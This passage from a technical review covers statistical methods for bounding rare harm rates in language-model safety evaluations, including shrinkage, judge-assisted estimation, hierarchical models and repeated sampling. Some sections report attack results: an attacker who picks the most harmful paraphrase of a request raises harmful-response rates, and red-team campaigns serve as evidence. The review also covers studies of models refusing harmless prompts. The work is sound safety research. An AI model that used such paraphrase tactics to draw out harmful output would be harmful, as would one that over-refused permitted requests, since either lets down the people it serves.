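The regression used embeddings of the questions, the model's confidence in its answers, an indicator for each model and an indicator for each task. Fogliato and colleagues removed these inputs one at a time. The error rose most without the model indicators or the confidence scores, and changed little without the embeddings or the task indicators.

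The predictions varied between models but hardly between tasks for the same model. In effect, the method mostly pulled each category towards the model's overall accuracy and made little use of similarities between topics. The gains are therefore evidence for pooling across categories, but only weak evidence for weighting them by similarity.

A better embedding might help more. The researchers embedded the text with a standard BERT encoder, an early language model, and averaged the embeddings over each category. A few hundred category results may also be too few for a regression to find the relevant directions in so many dimensions. An evaluation with 50 harm categories would have the same difficulty.

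### Coverage on average across categories

The intervals in this test come from *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020). A common older version assumes that the true rates follow a normal distribution around their predictions. If they don't, the average coverage of a nominal 95% interval across categories can be as low as 74%. The robust version widens the interval enough to keep average coverage at 95% or more for any distribution with the same variance. This guarantee holds approximately when there are many categories and each direct estimate is close to normally distributed.

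This guarantee is for the average over all categories. With 50 categories, it can hold even if the intervals for the same two are wrong in every evaluation.

Suppose an evaluation has 50 categories with 100 prompts each, and the true harm rate is 10% in 49 categories and 25% in the last one. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every direct estimate is normally distributed with a standard error of 3 percentage points. Assume also that the analyst knows how much the true rates vary and shrinks the estimates towards the overall average of 10.3%.

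The true rates have a variance of 4.4 squared percentage points and the sampling variance is 9, so w is 4.4/13.4, or 0.33. The dangerous category's estimate is then 10.3% + 0.33 × 14.7%, or 15.1% on average. The robust method multiplies the standard error of the shrunken estimate by about 4.9 instead of 1.96, which gives a typical interval from 10.3% to 19.9%. The interval reaches the true rate of 25% in fewer than one evaluation in a million.

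| | 49 ordinary categories | Dangerous category | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 10% | 25% | 10.3% |
| Coverage of the direct interval | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage of the robust shrunken interval | Almost 100% | Almost 0% | 98% |
| Mean squared error, direct (squared points) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mean squared error, shrunken (squared points) | 1.0 | 98 | 3.0 |

Shrinkage reduces the average error by two thirds but makes the error for the dangerous category 11 times as large. A benchmark that reports only averages over categories would show an improvement.

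Armstrong and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that researchers who shrink their estimates have already put the performance of the group ahead of that of each member, and that intervals should reflect the same choice. In their study of how American neighbourhoods affect children's later incomes, the robust intervals were 75–88% shorter than the ordinary ones. Reductions this large are possible only without guaranteed coverage for each unit. They cite a 1961 result by Pratt, which implies that 95% intervals with that guarantee can be at most 15% shorter than the usual ones, even when optimised for the true values.

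Fogliato and colleagues give a similar warning for benchmarks. An evaluator who cares about only some categories should not choose a method because its average error is low, and treating an average guarantee as a guarantee for each category may lead to unsupported conclusions. The warning applies to a safety claim about phone tracking because that claim concerns a single category.

The basic robust method also assumes that the spread of true rates around their predictions is unrelated to the standard errors. Harm rates almost always violate this assumption, because when rates are low, a higher rate means a larger standard error for the same number of prompts. Armstrong and colleagues offer a version that estimates the spread separately for different standard errors, but it needs more categories.

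### Judge scores as extra data

Evaluators can also leave other categories alone and collect judge scores within the category itself. LACE, the method from Zhang and colleagues, combines these scores with a random sample of human labels:

estimate = labelled average − b × (judge's average on the labelled sample − judge's average on all responses)

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 phone-tracking responses an average harm probability of 12%. People label 100 of them and find 9 harmful. The judge's average on those 100 is 8%, so the labelled sample happened to be milder than the full set. With b = 0.8, the estimate is 9% − 0.8 × (8% − 12%), or 12.2%.

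The judge doesn't have to be accurate. If it scores every response 10 points too high, both of its averages rise by 10 points and the difference between them stays the same. Because the labelled sample is random, this difference is zero on average, so for any fixed b the correction affects only the estimate's precision, not its expected value. LACE estimates the best value of b from the labels and can use several signals at once, each with its own coefficient.

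The same formula works with similarity weights. For example, to estimate accuracy at a given difficulty, LACE computes all the averages with kernel weights centred on that difficulty. The judge scores still do not change the target, but the target is now a smoothed rate, and its smoothing bias remains a separate term in the theory.

Local versions of prediction-powered inference (PPI) are closely related methods. PPI uses a machine-learning model to predict the missing labels, then corrects the predictions using the labels that exist. *Local Prediction-Powered Inference* (Gu and Xia, 2024) applies this idea to local linear regression, which fits a straight line to the data near the target and gives nearby points more weight. The theory assumes that the true curve has a bounded second derivative. In a test on water-quality data, the method reduced the variance of the estimate at 85% of target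 points but improved its accuracy at only 61%. On air-quality data, the figures were 70% and 54%. This kind of correction reduces noise but doesn't remove smoothing bias, which may explain part of the gap between variance and accuracy improvements.

Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Conditional Inference*, learn the similarity weights from a large set of unlabelled inputs. A poor predictor widens their confidence intervals, but the coverage is still correct in large samples. However, the method needs the true rate to be a smooth function of the inputs, and the analyst must smooth so little that the remaining bias is negligible. For one standard family of kernels, the rate must have more than half as many derivatives as the inputs have dimensions, so a 768-dimensional embedding would require more than 384. The analyst therefore still needs the smoothness bound, even with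 an accurate judge.

### The measured gain from LACE

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods on three models, using eight benchmarks of 500 questions each. They collected six signals per question, including judge scores, comparisons with other models' answers and the model's stated confidence. Each method was given 50, 100 or 200 of the 500 correct labels, and they repeated each test with 100 random choices of labels. The table gives the mean squared error of a kernel average of the labels alone, divided by each method's mean squared error, so higher is better.

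| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| LACE, all six signals | 5.53 |
| Regression on all signals, without correction | 2.65 |
| Conditional PPI | 1.26 |
| LACE, one judge score | 1.05 |
| Local PPI | 0.62 |

LACE had the lowest error in all 72 combinations of benchmark, model and number of labels. A single judge score gave almost no improvement, so the gain depended on combining signals. Local PPI did worse than using the labels alone. In this test it used the raw judge score as its prediction, with no coefficient to reduce the influence of a poor judge.

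The comparison favours LACE in one respect, because the target is a smoothed accuracy curve with the same kernel and bandwidth that LACE uses. Local PPI fits a line instead of an average, so it estimates a slightly different curve. The test also used an adapted version of the original conditional PPI algorithm.

The gain of 5.5 also leaves out a source of error that matters for a harm rate. The 500 questions are only a sample of all possible questions, and the judge can't reduce the uncertainty this causes. For the rate in the wider population, Zhang and colleagues derive a gain of

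1 / (1 − (1 − π)R²)

where π is the share of items with labels and R² is the share of the variation in the labels that the signals explain. This can't exceed 1/π. With 200 labels for 500 questions, the maximum is 2.5, although the measured gain was 5.4. Their formulas for separate groups allow a rough conversion. A measured gain of 5.4 corresponds to a gain of a little under 4 for the population rate with 50 labels, and to about 2 with 200.

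All eight tests localised on a single number, such as difficulty, school grade or question length, and the theory doesn't extend to high-dimensional embeddings. The experiments therefore show that easily obtained signals can reduce noise, but they don't test whether prompts with similar embeddings have similar rates.

### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical model treats the categories' rates as draws from a common distribution, and estimates the rates together with the centre and spread of that distribution. Estimates for categories with little data move towards the centre, as in empirical Bayes. In a hierarchical model, though, the analyst also places prior distributions on the centre and spread, so the model can account for uncertainty about them.

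The UK AI Security Institute built a software package for such models, which *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Many evaluators may find the output easier to use than a confidence interval. Arawjo, whose own software doesn't use Bayesian methods, notes that Bayesian probability statements are closer to how practitioners already (mis)read confidence intervals.

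With so few data points, the prior for the spread between categories strongly influences the estimates. In their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, and describe their priors as "mildly informative". This is reasonable for their data, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimates stayed close to the raw averages because there were so many answers.

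The same prior would be extremely strong for a narrow category with rare harms. It implies a chance of about 1 in 7,000 that a category's odds of harm are more than twice the central value. If the other categories had similar harm rates centered on 0.5%, and 2 of the 20 phone-tracking prompts (10%) produced harmful responses, the estimate for phone tracking would rise only from 0.50% to 0.51%.

The prior acts as a tight smoothness bound, although an evaluator might not recognise it as one. Luettgau and colleagues advise analysts to simulate data from the prior before fitting the model, to check that its implications are sensible. For rare harms, this check should include the probability that one category is 10 or 20 times as dangerous as the rest. Luettgau and colleagues also note that others can criticise a prior once it is published. A wider prior would give the 2 failures more weight,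 but it would also give a higher upper bound after 20 prompts without a failure.

Later work has focused on variation within a category. In an agent benchmark with 165 tasks, Luettgau and colleagues found that models usually passed or failed all their attempts at a task, so they switched to a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that a model of this type also fitted the results of a mathematics benchmark and an agent benchmark much better than a binomial one. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive uncertainty estimates that separate randomness across repeated runs from differences between tasks, because the intervals are too narrow without that separation.

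*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with three simpler methods, including a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of results. As the amount of data changed, the hierarchical estimates of how much extra reasoning helps an agent changed only a quarter as much as the cluster bootstrap's. Stable estimates are useful to an evaluator with a small budget, but they don't guarantee good coverage, because a model with a strong prior gives stable estimates even when the prior is wrong, as the phone-tracking example shows.

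### From accuracies to rare harms

The resampling experiments measure how often models answer questions correctly. Even Toxigen, the benchmark closest to safety in the test by Fogliato and colleagues, measures how well a model detects hate speech, not how often the model produces it. Wrong answers are common on such benchmarks, so even a small sample from a category usually contains some. When harms are rare, most small samples contain no failures, and several of the methods then stop working as intended.

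Fogliato and colleagues estimate the sampling variance of an accuracy as Z(1 − Z)/n. If none of a category's 20 prompts produces a harmful response, this variance is zero, so the shrinkage formula gives the direct estimate all the weight and uses no data from related categories. The estimated harm rate is then 0%, and its interval has no width. The normal approximation had the same defect in the binomial simulations.

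An analyst could calculate the variance from the pooled harm rate instead. Suppose 50 categories have 20 prompts each, and five of the categories have one failure each, which makes the pooled rate 0.5%. Sampling noise alone would produce this much variation, so the estimate of A is zero. If the method shrinks all the categories towards the pooled rate, it then assigns each one a harm rate of 0.5%.

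A dangerous category could easily be among them. If its true harm rate is 10%, it will have at most one failure in 39% of evaluations. It would then look like the harmless categories, about four or five of which will have a failure by chance. Adding prompts to the other categories would make the pooled rate more precise but wouldn't reveal the dangerous category.

Testing more categories would help the evaluators learn how common dangerous ones are, but slowly. Suppose they knew the exact harm rates of 50 categories drawn at random from a larger population, and all 50 were low. By the same formula as for clean prompts, up to 5.8% of the categories in that population could still be dangerous. Evaluators also rarely choose categories at random. They may add phone tracking to an evaluation because they suspect a weakness there, in which case the other categories are a poor guide to it.

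Judge scores come from the category itself, so using them requires no assumption about other categories. But LACE can't estimate how much weight to give the scores if every labeled response is harmless, and the harmful responses that the judge misses limit how low a bound evaluators can prove. Suppose the judge flags a few of 1,000 phone-tracking responses and people check all of those. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the unflagged responses are harmful, people still have to label 299 of them, chosen at random, and find none harmful. A 1% bound without a judge requires the same number of labels. The judge mainly helps evaluators find failures sooner and so identify dangerous categories, but it does little to help them certify that a category is safe.

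Shrunken estimates can still help evaluators decide where to test next, since the decision covers many categories at once and a mistake only means running some extra prompts. For a published upper bound on phone tracking, only the direct figure of 13.9% does not depend on any assumption about how the categories are related.

Researchers could run the resampling design on harm rates directly, but the full benchmark would have to be far larger. To estimate a harm rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, they would need about 1,500 labelled responses per category, or about 75,000 for each model across 50 categories.

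## Repeated sampling of language models: do similar prompts fail at similar rates?

Evaluators can run the same prompt a thousand times, whereas a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same patient to measure that patient's risk of a complication. Evaluators can use these runs to bound the prompt's harm rate without assuming anything about other prompts, so the impossibility results apply only to untested prompts. Repeated runs also show how much harm rates differ between prompts, which makes them the best available evidence on whether a smoothness bound is realistic.

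### Five prompts run a thousand times

Labels vary between runs of the same prompt and between prompts. If evaluators run five prompts 1,000 times each, they learn those five harm rates almost exactly, but they still have data on only five prompts.

Suppose 10% of the prompts in a category always produce a harmful response and the rest never do. If evaluators sample 5,000 responses from five random prompts, there is a 59% chance that none of the five is a harmful prompt and all 5,000 responses are harmless. If they instead ran 5,000 different random prompts once each, they would see about 500 harmful responses.

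A category like this, where every prompt always fails or never fails, is the worst case for repeated runs. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the category's harm rate in that case, after 5,000 harmless responses. The last two columns give the effective sample size under the standard correction for clustered data that Kaur describes:

effective sample size = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per prompt, and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt.

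| Design | Worst-case upper bound | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.1 | Effective sample size, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 prompts, 1,000 runs each | 45.1% | 50 | 6 |
| 50 prompts, 100 runs each | 5.8% | 459 | 62 |
| 500 prompts, 10 runs each | 0.6% | 2,632 | 610 |
| 5,000 prompts, 1 run each | 0.06% | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If every prompt had the same harm rate, ρ would be zero and all four designs would give a bound of 0.06%. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, because the correction only approximates the variance. A beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own rate, accounts for the correlation directly.

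Running the 20 clean phone-tracking prompts more times would leave the assumption-free bound at 13.9%. If 13.9% of the prompts in a category always fail, 5% of evaluations would still draw 20 clean prompts.

### How failures are spread over prompts

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) tested four models on about 225 prompts, five from each AIR-BENCH risk category. In the first comparison, each model answered every prompt three times at temperature zero. On average, 14.4% of responses were failures, but all of them came from 18.3% of the prompt–model pairs. Several prompts failed all three times.

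If every run had failed independently at a rate of 14.4%, only 63% of pairs would have had three clean runs. Under a beta-binomial model, the two observed figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between runs of the same pair and a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points in the pairs' failure rates. Part of this spread comes from differences between models, since one model failed 31.9% of the time and the others 7–11%. Sampling at temperature zero also makes repeated responses more alike than they would be in ordinary use.

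With a correlation of 0.8, tripling the number of runs per prompt reduces the variance of the estimated average by 13%, while tripling the number of prompts reduces it by 67%.

Broadwater then ran each prompt 100 times at temperature zero and 50 or 20 times at higher temperatures. It concluded that a few runs per prompt underestimate the risk. More runs increase the share of prompts that fail at least once, but they don't change the expected failure rate for a fixed set of prompts, because every run of a prompt has the same chance of failing.

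In a companion study by the same researcher, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Gemma 3N scored 0.978 out of 1 with three runs for each of 90 prompts. The labels from 100 runs of the same prompts imply a score of about 0.88 on the same scale. This gap is too large to be sampling noise, so the two sets of runs were probably scored differently.

The rates also depend heavily on the definition of a failure. Gemma's rate was 5.4% when only harmful content counted, and 19.5% when responses that avoided the request without clearly refusing also counted. GPT-OSS-20B had rates of 1.3% and 1.7% under these definitions, and 7.8% when incoherent answers were also included. Evaluators who assume a limit D on the difference between two groups' harm rates therefore have to state which definition D refers to.

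*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) used more prompts and fewer runs per prompt. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each responded to 876 harmful requests 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

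Larsen emphasises this instability, but the same figures show how much the prompts differ. Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time overall. If every prompt had the same chance of refusal on each run, fewer than 1% of prompts would have received the same label 20 times, but 81.6% did. Most of the variation was therefore between prompts, as in Broadwater's data.

The share of prompts with changing labels rose with temperature, from 5–12% at temperature 0 to 13–24% at temperature 1. Judge errors caused some of these changes. For Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0, labels changed on 81 prompts, and judge errors alone explained at least nine of them.

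Larsen also sorted the prompts into 12 topics by keyword. Models fully complied with requests for copyrighted text 45.9% of the time, and 89% of those prompts were highly unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Even counting partial compliance, no model complied with more than 21.5% of requests overall, so the copyright rate was at least 24 percentage points above the average. An estimate of the copyright rate based on the other topics would have been far too low.

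### Changes of wording

Paraphrase experiments test more directly whether two versions of the same request fail at similar rates, which we can't infer from differences between topics. The results of these experiments are mixed.

*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) paraphrased harmful requests in several languages. Paraphrasing raised the overall share of successful attacks for WildGuardMix, where a request sits inside a long adversarial text, but not for HarmBench, where each request is a single direct sentence. The paper explains that a paraphrase mostly restates a direct sentence but can change the whole framing of a long text.

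The HarmBench average hides differences between individual requests. When the researchers compared each request with its paraphrases in the same language, the paraphrase had the higher success rate more often than the original did for four of the models. The average did not reflect this because a few combinations of language and request had high success rates and dominated it.

An attacker can choose the most effective paraphrase of a request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures how much this helps, using 100 harmful requests and paraphrases written by Grok-3. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response in 100 runs.

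| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17% | 64% |

These shares alone do not determine the harm rates, which also depend on how much the rate varies between requests. If all the requests had the same harm rate, Llama's figures would correspond to a rise from 0.12% to 0.94%, which is about eightfold but only 0.8 percentage points. If the vulnerable requests failed on every run, the shares would equal the harm rates, and the difference would be 50 percentage points.

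Picking the worst of several paraphrases also raises the share, even if paraphrasing has no effect on average. If eight unrelated requests each have an 11% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 100 runs, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them will. The experiment is therefore good evidence about attackers who try many wordings, but weak evidence about the average difference between a request and its paraphrase.

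A smoothness bound also needs a measure of distance between prompts. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) has a suitable design, with 370 harmful requests in five versions each. To make one of the versions, the researchers translate the request into a linguistically distant language and back, and keep the result only if its similarity to the original falls within a chosen range. They avoid asking a safety-trained model to rephrase the requests, because it would refuse or distort many of them. They conclude that testing a single wording understates how much safety depends on wording.

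### Refusals of harmless requests

Several studies instead measure how often models refuse harmless prompts. These rates don't measure harm, but they show how abruptly a model's decisions can change between similar prompts.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) took 2,000 harmless prompts, added paraphrases to reach 10,724, and ran each prompt once at temperature zero. They compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, and counted a refusal as "confusing" if a score based on the model's embeddings and token probabilities exceeded a threshold. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused 4.7% of the prompts, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were confusing, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. Two models with the same overall refusal rate can therefore differ greatly in how consistently they treat similar prompts.

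When each prompt is either accepted or refused, two paraphrases can differ by 100 percentage points, but the average difference must be small if refusals are rare. GPT-4o-mini refused 3.8% of the prompts, so two random paraphrases can get different decisions at most 7.6% of the time. Likewise, when harms are rare, the average difference can be low even if a few prompts are very dangerous.

The effect of wording also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) varied how strictly the instructions demanded an answer. When models had to rate how offensive a text was, they refused most often under the least strict wording, with refusal rates between 40% and 74% for five of the models. When they had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the wording made little or no difference.

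*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for sudden refusals. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model also learns to react to harmless phrases that occur in them. When the researchers reworded such phrases to be less similar to the training requests, the model refused less often. This is some evidence that similar prompts have similar refusal rates, since refusals spread from the training examples to similar text. It also suggests why a narrow category could be dangerous. If the training examples included requests to track employees but none to track former partners, the model might refuse requests about former partners less reliably.

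### Similar words with different intent

XSTest, a 2023 test set, started a line of work on prompts that look dangerous but aren't. It contrasts these with unsafe prompts in similar wording. For example, a safe prompt that uses a violent verb in its technical sense may be paired with an unsafe one that uses the verb literally. Later sets, such as OR-Bench and PHTest, contain much larger numbers of these harmless prompts, which are generated.

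An ideal model answers the safe prompt and refuses the unsafe one, so its refusal rates differ by 100 percentage points between two texts that may have nearly the same embedding. Its harm rates are both 0%, because neither response is harmful. A model that answers both prompts has harm rates of 0% and 100%. The two harm rates are therefore similar only if the model handles the unsafe prompt well, and evaluators are trying to find out whether it does.

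A question about finding one's own lost phone resembles a request to track a former partner's phone, but answering the question is harmless. If the 400 similar prompts in the running example included many such questions, their low failure rate would be little evidence about phone tracking. Evaluators therefore have to choose neighbours only from requests that would be harmful to fulfil, and they cannot identify these with an embedding alone.

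### How large a difference to assume

In the running example, pooling helps only if D is below about 13 percentage points, and a harm rate below 5% can be claimed only if D is at most 3.7 points. The table compares the measurements with these limits.

| Source | Comparison | Difference it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| *How I Aligned Your Model* | Direct requests and their paraphrases | No increase on average |
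| *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* | Requests and their worst paraphrase (Llama) | 0.8 to 50 points, depending on how often the vulnerable requests fail |
| Anonto and colleagues | Refusals of harmless paraphrases (GPT-4o-mini) | At most 7.6 points on average |
| Larsen | Copyright requests and the average request | At least 24 points |
| Broadwater | Prompt–model pairs across all categories | Standard deviation of about 31 points |

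A small D is plausible for paraphrases of short, direct requests, at least on average. Evaluators could then treat the paraphrases as one group and bound its average harm rate. That average is a poor guide to the harm rate of a single untested wording, because some wordings are much more dangerous than others.

For different topics, D can be large enough to make borrowing useless. Tracking a former partner and tracking an employee are different topics for safety training, even though the sentences are similar. The paraphrase results therefore do not justify a D of 1 or 2 points for the running example.

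Evaluators could measure this kind of difference directly by choosing 19 pairs of neighbouring categories at random, testing each category with many different prompts, and recording the difference in harm rates within each pair. If phone tracking and its neighbours were a 20th random pair, the largest of the 19 differences would be a 95% upper limit on D. To bound each rate at 1%, evaluators would need about 300 prompts per category with no harmful responses, or 11,400 prompts in total.

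### Rare failures on a given prompt

Even for one fixed prompt, direct sampling takes many responses when failures are rare. Showing that a harm rate is below 0.001% requires about 300,000 responses, all of them harmless. Two recent methods use the model's token probabilities to get more information from each run.

Nazeri and colleagues compute a lower bound on a prompt's harm rate. They treat all possible responses as a tree in which each branch adds one token. The probability of a response is the product of the token probabilities along its path. An algorithm explores the most promising branches and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The true harm rate can't be lower than this sum, since unexplored branches can only add to it. The bound holds with certainty, not just 95% confidence, even if the search is poorly guided.

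For one prompt given to Llama 3.2 3B, with a budget of 1,000 tokens, direct sampling found no failures and gave 95% intervals from zero to about 4–5%. The tree search proved that the harm rate was above zero, with lower bounds of up to six in ten million. A lower bound can refute a claim that a model never produces a certain output, but it can't certify a prompt as safe. The method requires that a response, once harmful, stays harmful whatever text follows. The experiments mostly ensured this by checking for a few listed words, whereas a judge that reads the full response might change its verdict after a later sentence.

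Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a three-step method to estimate the rate of failures that fine-tuning has made rare.

1. Amplify: compare the token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning, and push them back in the opposite direction. A number α sets the strength. The fine-tuned model is at α = −1, the original model is at α = 0, and failures become common at higher values.
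2. Locate: sample responses at several values of α without labelling them, and measure how far their distribution has moved from the original model's. Use this to choose a value α* just before the failure rate levels off.
3. Estimate: label about 1,000 responses at α*. The share of failures gives the amplified rate, and the token probabilities of the failed responses show how quickly the rate changes with α.

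The method then extrapolates to the natural rate:

log P(α) = log P(α*) + (α − α*) × slope

This assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly between the amplified and natural settings. In the main example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α* = 4.5, which is 5.5 steps from the fine-tuned model. If the slope is 1.5, the estimated natural rate is 0.003%. An error of 0.2 in the average slope would change the estimate by a factor of 3.

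Reichherzer and colleagues compared 41 ALE estimates with direct measurements, some of which used hundreds of thousands of runs. Of the estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate, including some for rates of a few in 100,000. The worst underestimate was 12% of the measured rate, and its 95% interval, from 6% to 26% of that rate, excluded the measured rate itself. ALE therefore gives useful estimates but doesn't guarantee an upper bound.

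As a check, importance sampling can give a second estimate from the same responses without assuming a straight line. It reweights each failure by how much more or less likely it is under the natural model than under the amplified one. But it misses kinds of failure that the amplified model rarely produces, and its estimate for one coding task was less than 2% of the measured rate. The tests covered only one model, Qwen3-8B, and short pieces of code. Like a smoothness bound between prompts, the straight line is an assumption that evaluators can check only by collecting the large sample they wanted to avoid.

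### Time to the first unsafe response

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, make predictions for new prompts. They define T as the number of responses a model generates for a prompt until the first unsafe one. Their method gives each new prompt X a lower limit L(X) such that

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α

apart from an error term that shrinks with the sample size. If a prompt's harm rate is constant and 90% of its runs last at least 1,000 responses, that harm rate is at most about 0.01%.

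The method first trains a model to predict T from the prompt. It then lowers the predictions until few enough calibration prompts fail sooner than predicted. Most prompts would need too many runs to reach a failure, so the evaluators set a maximum number of runs for each one. They choose at random which prompts to run up to their maximum, and give those prompts more weight to represent the ones they skip. The maximum may depend on the prompt but not on the responses. The guarantee holds for any language model and any predictor, even if successive responses depend on one another, as when an attacker keeps revising an approach.

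Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentence beginnings, with about 30 million responses from a small Llama model. Coverage was close to the 90% target at every budget. Without calibration, the predictor was too cautious, and a simpler way of dividing up the runs gave invalid limits when the budget was small.

The error term weakens the guarantee for narrow categories, which have few prompts. Even in the best case, where all calibration prompts are fully tested, the theorem allows coverage to fall 3 percentage points below the target with 20,000 prompts and 22 points below with 420, and it gives no guarantee with 20.

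The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over prompts, so coverage can reach the 90% target even if the limit is wrong for every phone-tracking request. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that coverage may not hold for prompts selected because their limits are especially high or low.

### What a clean result can show at a fixed budget

Kaur approaches rare harms from the other direction and asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose one hypothesis puts the harm rate at p and a safer one puts it at half of p. After n independent clean prompts, the odds of the more dangerous hypothesis fall by the factor

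((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

At p = 1%, 520 clean prompts reduce the odds of the dangerous hypothesis relative to the safer one by a factor of about 14. At p = 0.1%, they reduce the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Halving the odds takes 138 clean prompts at p = 1% and 13,862 at p = 0.01%. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds if p is below about one in 70,000. After 520 clean prompts, evaluators can still report an upper bound of 0.57%, but that bound doesn't distinguish between two much lower rates.

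A single failure in 520 prompts can be evidence for or against the dangerous hypothesis, depending on p. At p = 0.1%, it multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by about 1.5, but at p = 1% it favours the safer hypothesis, because we would expect about five failures if the dangerous one were true.

The same calculation applies to red-team campaigns, in which testers adapt their prompts to the model's earlier responses. Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial because its prompts depend on each other. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, its failure provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at p = 0.1%. If it would succeed against 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence. Teams therefore need to try their methods on a model known to be dangerous and estimate how often those methods would succeed against a safe one.

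Kaur also points out that relabelling or aggregating results afterwards cannot add evidence to them. This limits what similarity weights can do. For phone tracking, the 20 clean prompts multiply the odds of a 0.5% harm rate over a 1% rate by 1.1. If the 400 similar prompts had exactly the same harm rate as the category, all 420 results, including the two failures, would together multiply those odds by 2. That extra evidence depends on assuming the rates are equal. If the two groups' rates are unrelated, the factor stays at 1.1, whatever weights the evaluators choose.
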